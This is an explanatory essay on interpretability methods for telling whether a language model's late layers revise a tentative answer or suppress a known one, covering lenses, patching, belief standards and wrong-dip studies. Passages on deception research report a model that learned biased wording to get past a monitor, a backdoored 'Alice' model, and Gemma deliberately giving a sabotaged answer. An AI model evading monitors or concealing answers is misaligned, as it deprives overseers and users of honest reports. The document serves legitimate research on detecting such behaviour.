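# Telling suppression of a known answer from revision of a tentative one inside language models

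## How an answer is read from the middle of a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A stack of layers, often several dozen, computes each prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have tools that turn the unfinished state between two layers into a ranked list of possible answers. Sometimes the top answer halfway up the stack differs from the one the model outputs. The earlier answer may have been a rough guess that later layers rightly dropped, or it may have been correct and something in the late layers pushed it down. Anyone using these tools to check whether a model suppresses a known answer has to tell the two cases apart.

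### One pass through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one run of a transformer from input to output is called a forward pass. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) using a table of learned numbers called the embedding matrix. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

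Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at a token position the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is that vector after layer $\ell$, a layer makes two additions in turn:

$$h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}, \qquad h_{\ell} = h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell})$$

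The attention term combines the outputs of several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to its own position and every earlier one, but no later ones. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream. In the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model predicts the next token at the position of "is", and information about "Australia" can reach that position only through attention heads.

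The other term comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe one interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which the columns of the first matrix detect patterns and the rows of the second are the vectors added to the stream when those patterns are present.

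Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later one cancels it by writing the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this as a kind of memory management, clearing space that other layers can use. A late component that erases something may therefore just be freeing space.

After the last layer $L$, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

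$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the token probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole pass again for the next one. A three-token name therefore takes three passes, and the readings below concern the first token of an answer.

### Decoding an unfinished state

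Nothing in the mathematics stops a researcher from applying the final step early. A blogger who writes under the name nostalgebraist did so with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that the middle layers decoded into sensible words. The method has the name logit lens, and its formula is the model's own output step with an intermediate state put in:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_{\ell}) = W_U \,\text{Norm}(h_{\ell})$$

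*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the logit lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero. The model's true output is $W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_{\ell} + \text{everything the later layers add})$, whereas the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers did nothing.

nostalgebraist's examples from GPT-2 show what early candidates look like. The model was reading the abstract of a paper on its successor, GPT-3. After "an aut", the middle layers favoured "oreceptor", which would have made "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early leader was "million". The right word was "billion", but the model ended on a comma, so one wrong guess gave way to another. In a different test the text repeated the phrase "when people say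 plasma", and the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, though the word rose to the top only in the very last layers. Some trace of it must have been in the model all along, in a form the lens did not pick up. nostalgebraist warned that the method gives some of what is going on and not all of it.

The method is not guaranteed to work. A model could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer, so that they kept all their information but still decoded to gibberish. nostalgebraist tentatively suggested that it works because each layer adds to a running sum, which keeps the layers in roughly the same coordinates, and because a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

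On some models the raw lens fails badly, and this led Belrose and colleagues to the tuned lens. It puts a learned correction, different for each layer, in front of the same output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h_{\ell}) = W_U \,\text{Norm}(A_{\ell} h_{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The vector $b_{\ell}$ approximates what the later layers add on average, which is often far from zero. The matrix $A_{\ell}$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Together they form an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by a shift. Belrose and colleagues trained both by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the lens's output and the model's final output. Training does not use the correct next word, so a tuned lens predicts what the model will output from the state at one layer, whether or not that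 output is true.

### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. To build one for sentiment, a researcher runs many positive and negative sentences through the model, records the vectors at one layer, fits a boundary between the two groups and tests it on sentences not used in the fitting. A probe can also be trained to predict whether a statement is true. High accuracy means that the property can be worked out from the vectors, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that the model may not use that information. They also point out that the logit lens is a sort of probe, with tokens as its classes and the unembedding matrix as its weights.

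In activation patching, researchers change a model's internal state and observe the effect on its output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and saves the activations from a run on the Louvre prompt. During a run on the Colosseum prompt, the researcher replaces a chosen activation with its saved counterpart and checks the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks and that the rest of the model uses. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the technique to find out when a model commits to a kind of answer. They took the state from a question whose possible answers were "positive"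 and "negative" and put it into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

Ablation removes one component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model running. The crudest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Because the component may never normally output zero, many researchers instead use its average output over a large set of texts, or its output on another randomly chosen text, which makes ablation similar to patching. If a late attention head lowers an answer's score, ablating that head should raise the score. The logit lens amounts to zero ablation of every layer above the chosen one.

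Lenses and probes only observe. Patching and ablation intervene, and they alone bear directly on what causes an answer to change.

### Sydney, Canberra and the same curve twice

The table shows invented logits for a 32-layer model given the prompt "The capital of Australia is". For simplicity, each city is a single token. The last column gives Sydney's share of the probability when Sydney and Canberra are the only two options, which is $1/(1+e^{-(z_S - z_C)})$ for their logits $z_S$ and $z_C$.

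| Layer | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney minus Canberra | Sydney's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |

Sydney leads at layers 12 and 20 but has nearly disappeared by the final layer. Most readers will find this reassuring, because the late layers seem to correct the common mistake of naming Sydney, the more famous city, instead of Canberra, the capital.

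If the two names are swapped and the numbers stay the same, Canberra has 0.88 at layer 12, 0.62 at layer 20 and 0.05 at layer 32, and the model answers "Sydney". The curve is identical, but because the reader knows that Canberra is correct, the model now seems to have known the answer and suppressed it. Whether the late layers corrected a guess or suppressed a known answer depends on why the logits moved, which the shape of the trajectory does not show.

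A falling share also doesn't mean that anything acted against the early leader. In the original table, the gap between the two cities shifts by 5.0 from layer 12 to layer 32, and 3.0 of that comes from the rise in Canberra's logit. If Sydney's logit had stayed at 3.0 throughout, Canberra's would still have been higher at the end. Even the fall in Sydney's logit is hard to attribute to a particular component from the table alone, because the normalisation step rescales the whole vector at each reading.

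### Four things a vanished candidate could be

Gupta and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly very common words, many of which later layers replace. They interpret these tokens as statistical guesses, made before much of the context has reached the position being read. "Sydney" could be a better-informed guess of the same kind, since the city appears often in text about Australia.

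The word ranked first when a middle layer is decoded could be a step towards another answer. In the PatchLens demonstration, the prompt concerned the Eiffel Tower, and the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" decoded with "France" first and "Paris" third. When Lincroft and colleagues moved that state into a run on the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Since that state was enough to produce "Paris", "France" looks more like a step towards the answer than a competing answer, and the model would not lose an answer if "France" dropped from first place.

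The candidate could also be the answer to a different question from the one in the prompt. Sydney is Australia's largest city, and a model may retrieve that fact before it has settled which fact the prompt calls for. This possibility matters more when the prompt itself favors a false answer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models lists of examples with consistently wrong labels, followed by a new item to label. In one toy case, vegetables were labeled "sport". The models picked the true label more accurately in the middle layers than at the end. But if the task is to continue the list as it stands, the right label for a vegetable is "sport", and the true label answers the separate question of what the item is.

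Alternatively, the model may have known the answer and held it back. Halawi and colleagues began with this conjecture, that the model "knows" the right label but "says" the wrong one to imitate its examples. Their middle-layer readings are consistent with that account, but also with one in which the model just answers the question as it was posed.

The rest of this discussion uses two terms that apply equally to suppression and revision. A *candidate answer* is the answer that ranks first when someone decodes an intermediate state, before the final layer. An *override* is any late change in which answer ranks first, whatever the reason. Both versions of the Australian example contain an override somewhere between layers 20 and 32.

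A *revision* is an override that happens because later computation brings in information relevant to which answer is right. The new answer may still be wrong. In the swapped example, the late layers may have brought in the strong association between Australia and Sydney, which is weak evidence about the capital. The model would then have made a mistake without hiding an answer.

*Suppression* is an override that lowers an answer the model holds, for a reason unrelated to whether the answer is right. For example, if the prompt sets up a party game in which every reply must be false, a model that had "Canberra" and dropped it to follow the rules would have suppressed it, as the person who set the rules would expect. *Concealment* is suppression that serves to keep someone from learning the answer. If the model dropped "Canberra" so that a user who sincerely asked would believe the answer was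 Sydney, that would be concealment, and its logits could match those of the party game at every layer.

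## When a discarded answer counts as a belief and its loss as concealment

Saying that a model knew an answer and hid it implies both that the model held the answer in a way that counts as belief and that overriding it was concealment. Reading "Canberra" from a model's middle layers before it outputs "Sydney" doesn't establish either claim.

### Whether a language model believes anything

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a language model's ability to give a correct answer does not by itself show that it has beliefs. The simplest argument that it does starts from knowledge. Many large models can name the capital of France, so people naturally take them to know it, and almost all philosophers accept that whoever knows something also believes it. But things can carry information without knowing anything, as dictionaries and animal tracks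 in the snow do. A middle layer from which a researcher can decode "Canberra" might likewise carry information without the model believing it.

Their deeper doubt is whether a model's internal states are meant to be true, as beliefs are. A false belief is a mistake, but imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant is not. Training on text adjusts a model's internal states until they help to predict the next token. A state that helps with prediction serves its purpose even if it represents the world falsely, so on this argument it is not a belief, even when it is part of an accurate internal model of the world.

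The objection may not apply to models with further training. When human raters reward truthful answers, a model's internal states can acquire truth as an extra aim and so become beliefs, though Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can only reward what they think is true. If this is right, early candidate answers could be beliefs in a model tuned for truthfulness, but the ones nostalgebraist decoded from GPT-2 were not, because GPT-2 had only learned to continue text.

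Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a similar inference from what training optimised a system for to how the system works. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans still track the truth on many matters because doing so helps. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still not call a state a belief if it tracks truth only as a means. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a more practical standard, by which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. This standard seems more useful here because researchers can check whether a discarded answer helps to predict something the model does, and count it as a belief if so.

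Hofweber and colleagues also offer a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$. Put the question "Is it the case that $p$?" to the model, add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent, $as(p)$, and of all those that dissent, $ds(p)$, and take

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Hofweber and colleagues calculate a model's credence from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", leaving out evasions and other replies. If a model asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia gives 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Since the measure uses only the output, a model that had suppressed "Canberra" would count as believing that Sydney is the capital. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that they are measuring "revealed belief" and that the method fails for any model that has learned to lie.

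### Four standards for a candidate that leads briefly

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism inside the model that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to output. A lens that ranks "Canberra" first does not by itself reveal such a mechanism, because it scores a word that might come next, and the word could score well just because it appeared earlier in the prompt. They set four standards, each a matter of degree, for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

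Accuracy means that the readings are correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. A single reading can't meet or fail this standard. If the leader at layer 20 is the right capital for only a fifth of the world's countries, then "Canberra" at layer 20 is probably luck. High accuracy can also mislead, because other properties coincide with truth on almost any usable set of questions. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that had sorted true statements of common fact from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. For capitals, the obvious confounder is fame, since a layer that promoted each country's best-known city would get France right and Australia wrong.

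Coherence requires the readings to be consistent. If the model believes that Canberra is the capital, rewording the prompt should not change the reading, and the claim that Canberra is not the capital should be read as false. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the method to work on compound sentences, such as one that joins a claim about Canberra to a claim about Paris. A single run on one prompt cannot test any of these requirements. Coherence alone is also not enough to establish belief, since "most Westerners believe this" can be as consistent a property as "this is true".

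Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects, but it allows beliefs to be in different layers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that probes for truth worked better at later layers as sentences became logically more complex. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a method that used different layers for different sentences if some theory determined which layers to use. The standard rules out searching all the layers for one where the right answer happens to rank first and then declaring that the model's beliefs are in that layer.

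Use is the hardest standard for a short-lived candidate to meet. The model has to use the representation as one uses a belief, and researchers test this by altering the representation. In an invented example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. A researcher then pushes the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Showing that later layers read the state is not enough, because they read everything in the residual stream. In the PatchLens demonstration, the function of the state that decoded as "France" was to produce "Paris".

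The model may still use a candidate that leads only briefly. Attention heads at later positions read the middle-layer states of earlier positions, so "Canberra" at layer 20 can influence later words even if layer 28 removes it from its own position. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" and two sentences later describes the capital as an inland city. The discarded "Canberra" may have led to that description, but the model could equally have retrieved the fact again.

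None of the four standards specifies how long a representation must last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs have to stay stable during a single conversation. Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for revising beliefs do not yet apply to language models, because nobody has a clear notion of what counts as evidence for a model. Calling an override a revision therefore does not imply that the model is rational.

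### Guessing and being sure

Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that guessing is close to believing, so a first answer that was "only a guess" may still have been a belief. On his account, to think that something is so is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. Suppose one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. An onlooker can reasonably think the person with 48 will win, even though she will probably lose, but can't reasonably be sure of it, assert it outright or plan on it. Holguín does not rely on the claim that thinking and believing are the same, but he finds the case for it strong, since it is hard to make sense of a person who thinks it is raining and doesn't believe it.

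If he is right, a leading candidate might be a belief in this weak sense, and losing it would no more suggest concealment than changing one's mind about which horse will win a race. To say that the model knew the answer implies something stronger, closer to being sure.

An answer can even stop being the most probable one while its own probability rises. Holguín shows this with a race between three horses. One expert gives horses A, B and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. Someone who switches from the first expert to the second should stop thinking that A will win, although A's chance has gone up. Similarly, between two layers, "Canberra" might rise from 40% to 45% while "Sydney" rises from 35% to 50%.

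What a person thinks also depends on the question. Holguín imagines intelligence reports that put James Bond in London with a probability of 40%, and in Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich with 20% each. The best guess about his city is London, but the best guess about his country is Germany. Similarly, "Sydney" could lead as the answer to a question about the largest city and lose that lead when the question changes.

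Some candidates don't even count as guesses. A lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector it receives, so some token always comes first, even at layers where the model has nothing like an answer. A person, by contrast, can decline to guess, and Holguín accepts "I don't know" as a reasonable reply in his lotteries.

His distinction also complicates the standard of use. Goodman and Holguín (2022) hold in *Thinking and being sure* that what people think and what they are sure of both bear on how they should act, but in quite different ways. A gambler can back the favourite without being sure it will win. A model that relies on "Canberra" elsewhere might be using it as a settled fact or only as its best guess so far.

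### Which draft was the model's own

A layer can carry an answer without having beliefs, since it has no behaviour of its own to predict. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute beliefs to the model even when the representation sits at one layer. This raises the question of when a layer's answer becomes the model's. A well-known argument about human consciousness suggests that this question may sometimes have no answer.

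In *Time and the observer*, first published in 1992, Dennett and Kinsbourne (2011) argue against the idea of a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the brain where everything comes together to be experienced. In their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, processes across the brain settle different contents at different times and revise them over hundreds of milliseconds. No version is the official one, so the account a subject gives depends on when the experimenter asks.

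The colour phi illusion shows the difficulty. When two spots of different colours flash in quick succession a short distance apart, people see one spot that moves and abruptly changes colour on the way. The brain cannot supply the new colour until it has registered the second spot, yet the colour seems to change before the moving spot reaches the second position.

Anyone who believes in the Theater can explain such cases in two ways. A University of Southampton summary titled *Dennett* illustrates them with a woman who walks past without glasses but whom an observer remembers as wearing them. In an *Orwellian* revision, the observer saw her correctly and something then altered the memory, much as officials rewrite the archives in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a *Stalinesque* revision, the observer saw glasses from the start, because the falsification came before the experience,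 as in a show trial with a prepared script. Dennett holds that over very short intervals there is no difference in principle between the two. *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Theory of Consciousness*, a critical essay, lists this among the radical conclusions he draws from much less surprising premises.

The same choice arises for the model in which "Canberra" leads at layer 20 and "Sydney" at layer 32. On an Orwellian account, the model believed that Canberra was the capital and then lost the belief. On a Stalinesque account, it never believed this, because the late layers replaced the draft before it became a belief. Both accounts fit the same logits at every layer. Choosing between them requires naming the layer at which an answer starts to count as a belief, and nothing in the architecture marks such a layer.

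The next token depends directly on the final layer's state alone, so that layer fixes what the model outputs, but it leaves open what, if anything, the model believed at earlier layers. It corresponds to the button that people press in reaction-time experiments, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call a "peripheral finish line". A button press gives the time of the response but not the time of the experience.

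This is the best argument for giving up on some questions about discarded drafts, but it leaves much to measure. Dennett and Kinsbourne themselves describe the separate events that settle content in the brain as "precisely locatable in both space and time", and say that some of these states die out without a trace while others affect later speech, memory or behaviour. Whether a state left a trace is a causal question, and it is easier to study in a language model than in a brain because researchers can rerun the same input and change a single state. Looking early also disturbs the process less in a model than in a person, because a lens works on a copy of the vector.

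If replacing the layer-20 state changes the model's later sentences in one case and changes nothing in another, the two draft answers differ, even if nobody can say which of them the model believed. If two accounts predict the same result for every possible intervention, saying that the model "really knew" adds nothing to the measurements.

### From a lowered answer to a hidden one

Very different mechanisms can keep an answer from someone. Smith and colleagues sort them with a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986 for deception in animals. The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect's body, for example, fools predators all the time, and the insect cannot stop it. A late component that made rare place names less likely in every text would mislead users about Canberra in the same way.

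Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but does not require understanding anyone's mind. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, perhaps only because whining has got it into the garden before. Smith and colleagues also cite a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers if the user's name was Alice. The model probably carries out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

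Tactical deception, the highest level, is an action taken because of its effect on what someone else believes. A poker player who bluffs expects the opponent to fold, and would play differently against an opponent who could not be fooled. That sensitivity distinguishes bluffing from the dog's whining. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, conditioning is the more likely explanation. Researchers can test a model for this sensitivity by varying what the user already knows or could check, and seeing whether the answer changes.

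Training can produce behaviour that is hard to place on the scale. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself to judge. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell the two apart.

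A model can also withhold an answer openly. One prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a warning that the correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a letter and then added comments. In one case, it wrote that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's goal. If Gemma knew the right letter, it suppressed the answer, but it concealed very little because it announced what it was doing. Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have been trying to deceive and failed to hold back the disclaimer. Gemma may also have had nothing to hide, since a prompt can change what a model believes.

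Tactical deception seems less likely when the whole override happens within one forward pass. The most sophisticated examples that Smith and colleagues knew of in 2025 relied on written reasoning. They warned that deception without it would be harder to detect, and that models were becoming able to do more in a single pass. Late layers could also carry out a plan the model wrote earlier, so an investigation of an override should examine the preceding text as well as the layers.

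### Why a dropped guess is not blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess, they can point to a light there or say which way it is moving far more often than chance. A model that outputs "Sydney" while a middle layer decodes as "Canberra" can be compared to them, because in both cases information is present but does not reach the report.

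But blindsight is striking because patients act on information they cannot report. A lens reading does not show a model acting on information, because the researcher decodes the vector, much as one might decode a brain scan, and the model has not yet done anything with it. One wrong answer also does not show that the model is unable to report the information, since it might answer correctly if asked differently.

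A correctly dropped guess is even less like blindsight, in which damage keeps visual information out of the patient's reports. In the original Australian example, "Sydney" leads in the early layers but the model answers "Canberra", so its answer leaves out no truth about the capital. The guess was available to the late layers, but other information outweighed it. The model can still name Sydney when someone asks for the country's largest city.

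For the comparison with blindsight to fit, a model would have to fail to name Australia's capital however the question was phrased, yet give the distance to Canberra when asked how far Melbourne is from the seat of the Australian parliament. Even then, "concealment" would be the wrong word if the model could not produce the name, just as patients with blindsight are not hiding what they see.

### What has to be tested

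The claim that a model knew an answer and hid it can be wrong in several ways, and each takes different evidence to rule out. A lens may rank a word first when the model's internal state holds no answer, or it may rank a city first because the city is famous, and that city happens to be correct. To find out whether the answer was present, researchers need to check that their method of reading the state is accurate, coherent and uniform on many questions besides the one that raised the suspicion.

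Even if an answer was present, the model may have discarded it because of better information or a different reading of the question, so researchers also have to find out what makes the answer change. They can vary the evidence about capitals in one set of prompts, and the instructions, the audience or the penalty for a truthful reply in another. Revision should depend on the evidence, and suppression on the other factors. Tactical concealment should depend in particular on what the user believes or can check.

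Neither result would show that the model held the answer as more than a passing draft. To show that, researchers have to find other tasks in which the model relies on the answer it does not give. Such reliance would distinguish a belief from a leftover trace that the model does not use, and the kind of reliance would help to distinguish being sure from guessing. Researchers can test these methods on models that were trained to hold particular beliefs and then checked for them.

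The answer may have lost its lead because a rival overtook it, without anything holding it back. Researchers can test this by removing late components. If "Canberra" returns to first place when they remove one attention head, that head was either lowering the logit for "Canberra" or raising the one for "Sydney", and looking at the two logits separately helps to show which. The head might also usually correct mistakes, so researchers need to remove it on other questions too and see whether the model's answers get better or worse.

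## How later layers correct early guesses

Gupta and colleagues estimate that later layers replace 60 to 80% of the tokens that rank first in a language model's early layers. They cut off passages of English Wikipedia at random points and had four open models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) predict the next token. At every layer, they compared the token that a tuned lens ranked first with the model's final prediction. In Pythia, later layers replaced about 80% of the very common tokens that ranked first after layer 1, and almost all of the rarer ones.

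### Common words come first

The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia, one of them was the top prediction after the first layer more than 75% of the time, but they made up only about a third of the final predictions. The model has little context to use after one layer, so a common token is the safest guess. Gupta and colleagues call the overall pattern "guess-then-refine".

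Common words may lead in the early layers because of the lens rather than the model, since a tuned lens does best by predicting a common word when a state holds little information. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens so that "the" counted a thousand times less in training, and it was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. With the raw logit lens, rare tokens lead at first, which they attribute to its failure to decode early layers. The retraining test makes a simple training bias unlikely, but "the" may still have been the model's guess only in the sense that the state contained little else. Either way, the model did not hold an answer there that it could later suppress.

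Words also settle at different depths. In Pythia and Llama 3, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Facts with long answers took longest to settle. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27 of 32 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Researchers looking for a suppressed fact usually decode the first token of a name, so they should expect a rival token to lead at layer 20.

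Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school maths problems. If the output points against the stream, the layer is probably erasing something, and if it points the same way, the layer is strengthening what is there. Much of the first half of the network erased. From about the middle onwards, the layers mainly strengthened, and the logit lens's top five tokens quickly came to resemble the final top five. Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the prediction for the current token but had little effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. If late layers worked chiefly by erasing finished answers, the comparison of directions ought to look different. But this measure is coarse,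 because a layer could cancel the name of one city while strengthening much else.

Later layers can also turn right predictions wrong, so it helps to count changes in both directions. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares how often predictions change from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, between neighbouring layers. In the later layers, the rate of wrong-to-right changes rises more than the rate of right-to-wrong changes. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not hold for ordinary language models. In models that read both images and text, *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports abrupt late shifts in the predictions whether the final answer is right or wrong. When the picture and the text disagreed and the model answered correctly,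 the shift went towards the picture, or at least not away from it, in 89% of cases. An abrupt late shift alone is therefore not evidence that the model suppressed a known answer.

### Collecting the options, then choosing

Multiple-choice questions make the early guesses easier to follow, because only a few answers are possible. Gupta and colleagues used four such tasks. One was MMLU, a large set of exam questions with options A to D, and in another, the model labeled a sentence "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four solved examples. The researchers tracked the average rank of each option through the layers.

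The models first identified what kind of answer the question called for and only then selected one. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rose from far down the vocabulary ranking to the top few places. In the remaining layers, they stayed there but changed order until one ended up first.

The middle layers tend to favour a default answer. On MMLU, Pythia's top option kept changing, with some bias towards "A" in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. Other models had similar biases, and the smallest, GPT-2 XL, had extreme ones.

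These defaults can be mistaken for knowledge. Suppose a model reads a favourable film review, ranks "positive" above "negative" until the final layers, and then answers "negative". A researcher who decodes the middle layers will find the correct label there and see it disappear later. But the model would have ranked "positive" higher for a hostile review as well. To treat the middle-layer reading as an answer, the researcher has to show that it differs between favourable and hostile reviews.

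Patching also supports the two phases found with the lens. In the patching experiment described earlier, the model switched from letters to sentiment labels once the patch was applied at a late enough layer. In Pythia, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, this switch came close to the layer at which the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top places. In Llama 3 the lens put the switch too late, because "neutral", which was not an option, kept one of the top places, and on MMLU a lower-case letter sometimes took the place of a capital. Patching shows the depth at which the state fixes the set of options, but not how the model then chooses between "A" and "C", so the claim that the later layers reason about the options rests on the lens readings.

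### The wrong-dip

A stronger claim is that middle layers sometimes favour the wrong answer on questions that the model gets right. In the July preprint *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) tested 17 models with 278 minimal pairs. Each pair has two short contexts that differ only in something that reverses the answer, such as a "not", and the same two answer words apply to both. An invented example is "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open", each followed by the question whether cars can cross.

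For each context $x$ and layer $\ell$, Deng takes the gap between the logits of the two answers, here "yes" and "no", and then subtracts one context's gap from the other's:

$$\text{margin}_x(\ell) = z_{\ell}(\text{yes}) - z_{\ell}(\text{no}), \qquad \text{DiD}(\ell) = \text{margin}_a(\ell) - \text{margin}_b(\ell)$$

DiD stands for difference-in-differences. If a layer favours "yes" merely because it is a common word, the preference appears in both margins and cancels. With invented numbers for the bridge:

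| Depth | Margin, bridge open | Margin, bridge not open | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |

At the final layer, the model answers "yes" for the open bridge and "no" for the closed one, and the DiD is positive. Halfway through the layers, the DiD is negative because the state favours "yes" more strongly for the closed bridge than for the open one. Deng calls this kind of drop below zero a "wrong-dip" and measures its lowest point between 25% and 90% of the model's depth.

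"Wrong" here means opposite to the model's own final decision, but the models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so it nearly always means false as well. A dip can occur even when the wrong answer leads in only one context. In the table, "yes" leads halfway up in both contexts, and for the open bridge it is correct. The DiD measures which way the difference between the contexts pushes the answer, which a candidate read from a single context can't show. The lens exaggerates the dips in some models, so Deng checked that they were more than an effect of the lens by moving middle-layer states into a neutral context, and found that these states pushed the model towards the wrong word.

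If late layers correct these answers, weakening those layers should bring the errors back, mainly on the items with deep dips. Deng scaled down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream, in steps from full strength to nothing. In a 7B model, removing their contribution lowered accuracy on the 278 pairs only from 98% to 95%. Nearly all the answers that flipped were on items with deep dips. In the third of items with the deepest dips, 11.0% flipped, compared with none in the third with the shallowest.

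The contrast was larger on a separate set of 200 role-binding pairs, which test who did what to whom, as in "The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse". In the 7B model, 29.3% of the high-dip items flipped, compared with 3.4% of the low-dip items.

Even so, about 70% of the high-dip role-binding items kept their answers. Deng looked for dips up to 90% of the way through the network and weakened the layers from about 85% onwards, so in many cases the correction had probably happened before the weakened layers. Deng's compression experiments suggest that high-dip items are not just fragile ones that any damage would upset. When Deng simplified the weights of the late layers in small Qwen models, high-dip items were three to seven times as likely to fail. When Deng stored all the weights with fewer bits, which spreads the damage over the whole network, the depth of the dip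 hardly predicted failures.

Researchers who switch off late layers to uncover suppressed answers may instead find early wrong guesses. In Deng's models, when switching off these layers changed the answer, the new answer was usually a false one that the layers had been correcting.

It is less certain how far the result extends. Deng had the 7B model answer 96 short natural-language scenarios in its own words. When Deng removed the late contribution, 50% of high-dip items and 36% of low-dip items flipped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was large again, 48% versus 0%, when Deng scored the full wording of each option instead of having the model generate a reply.

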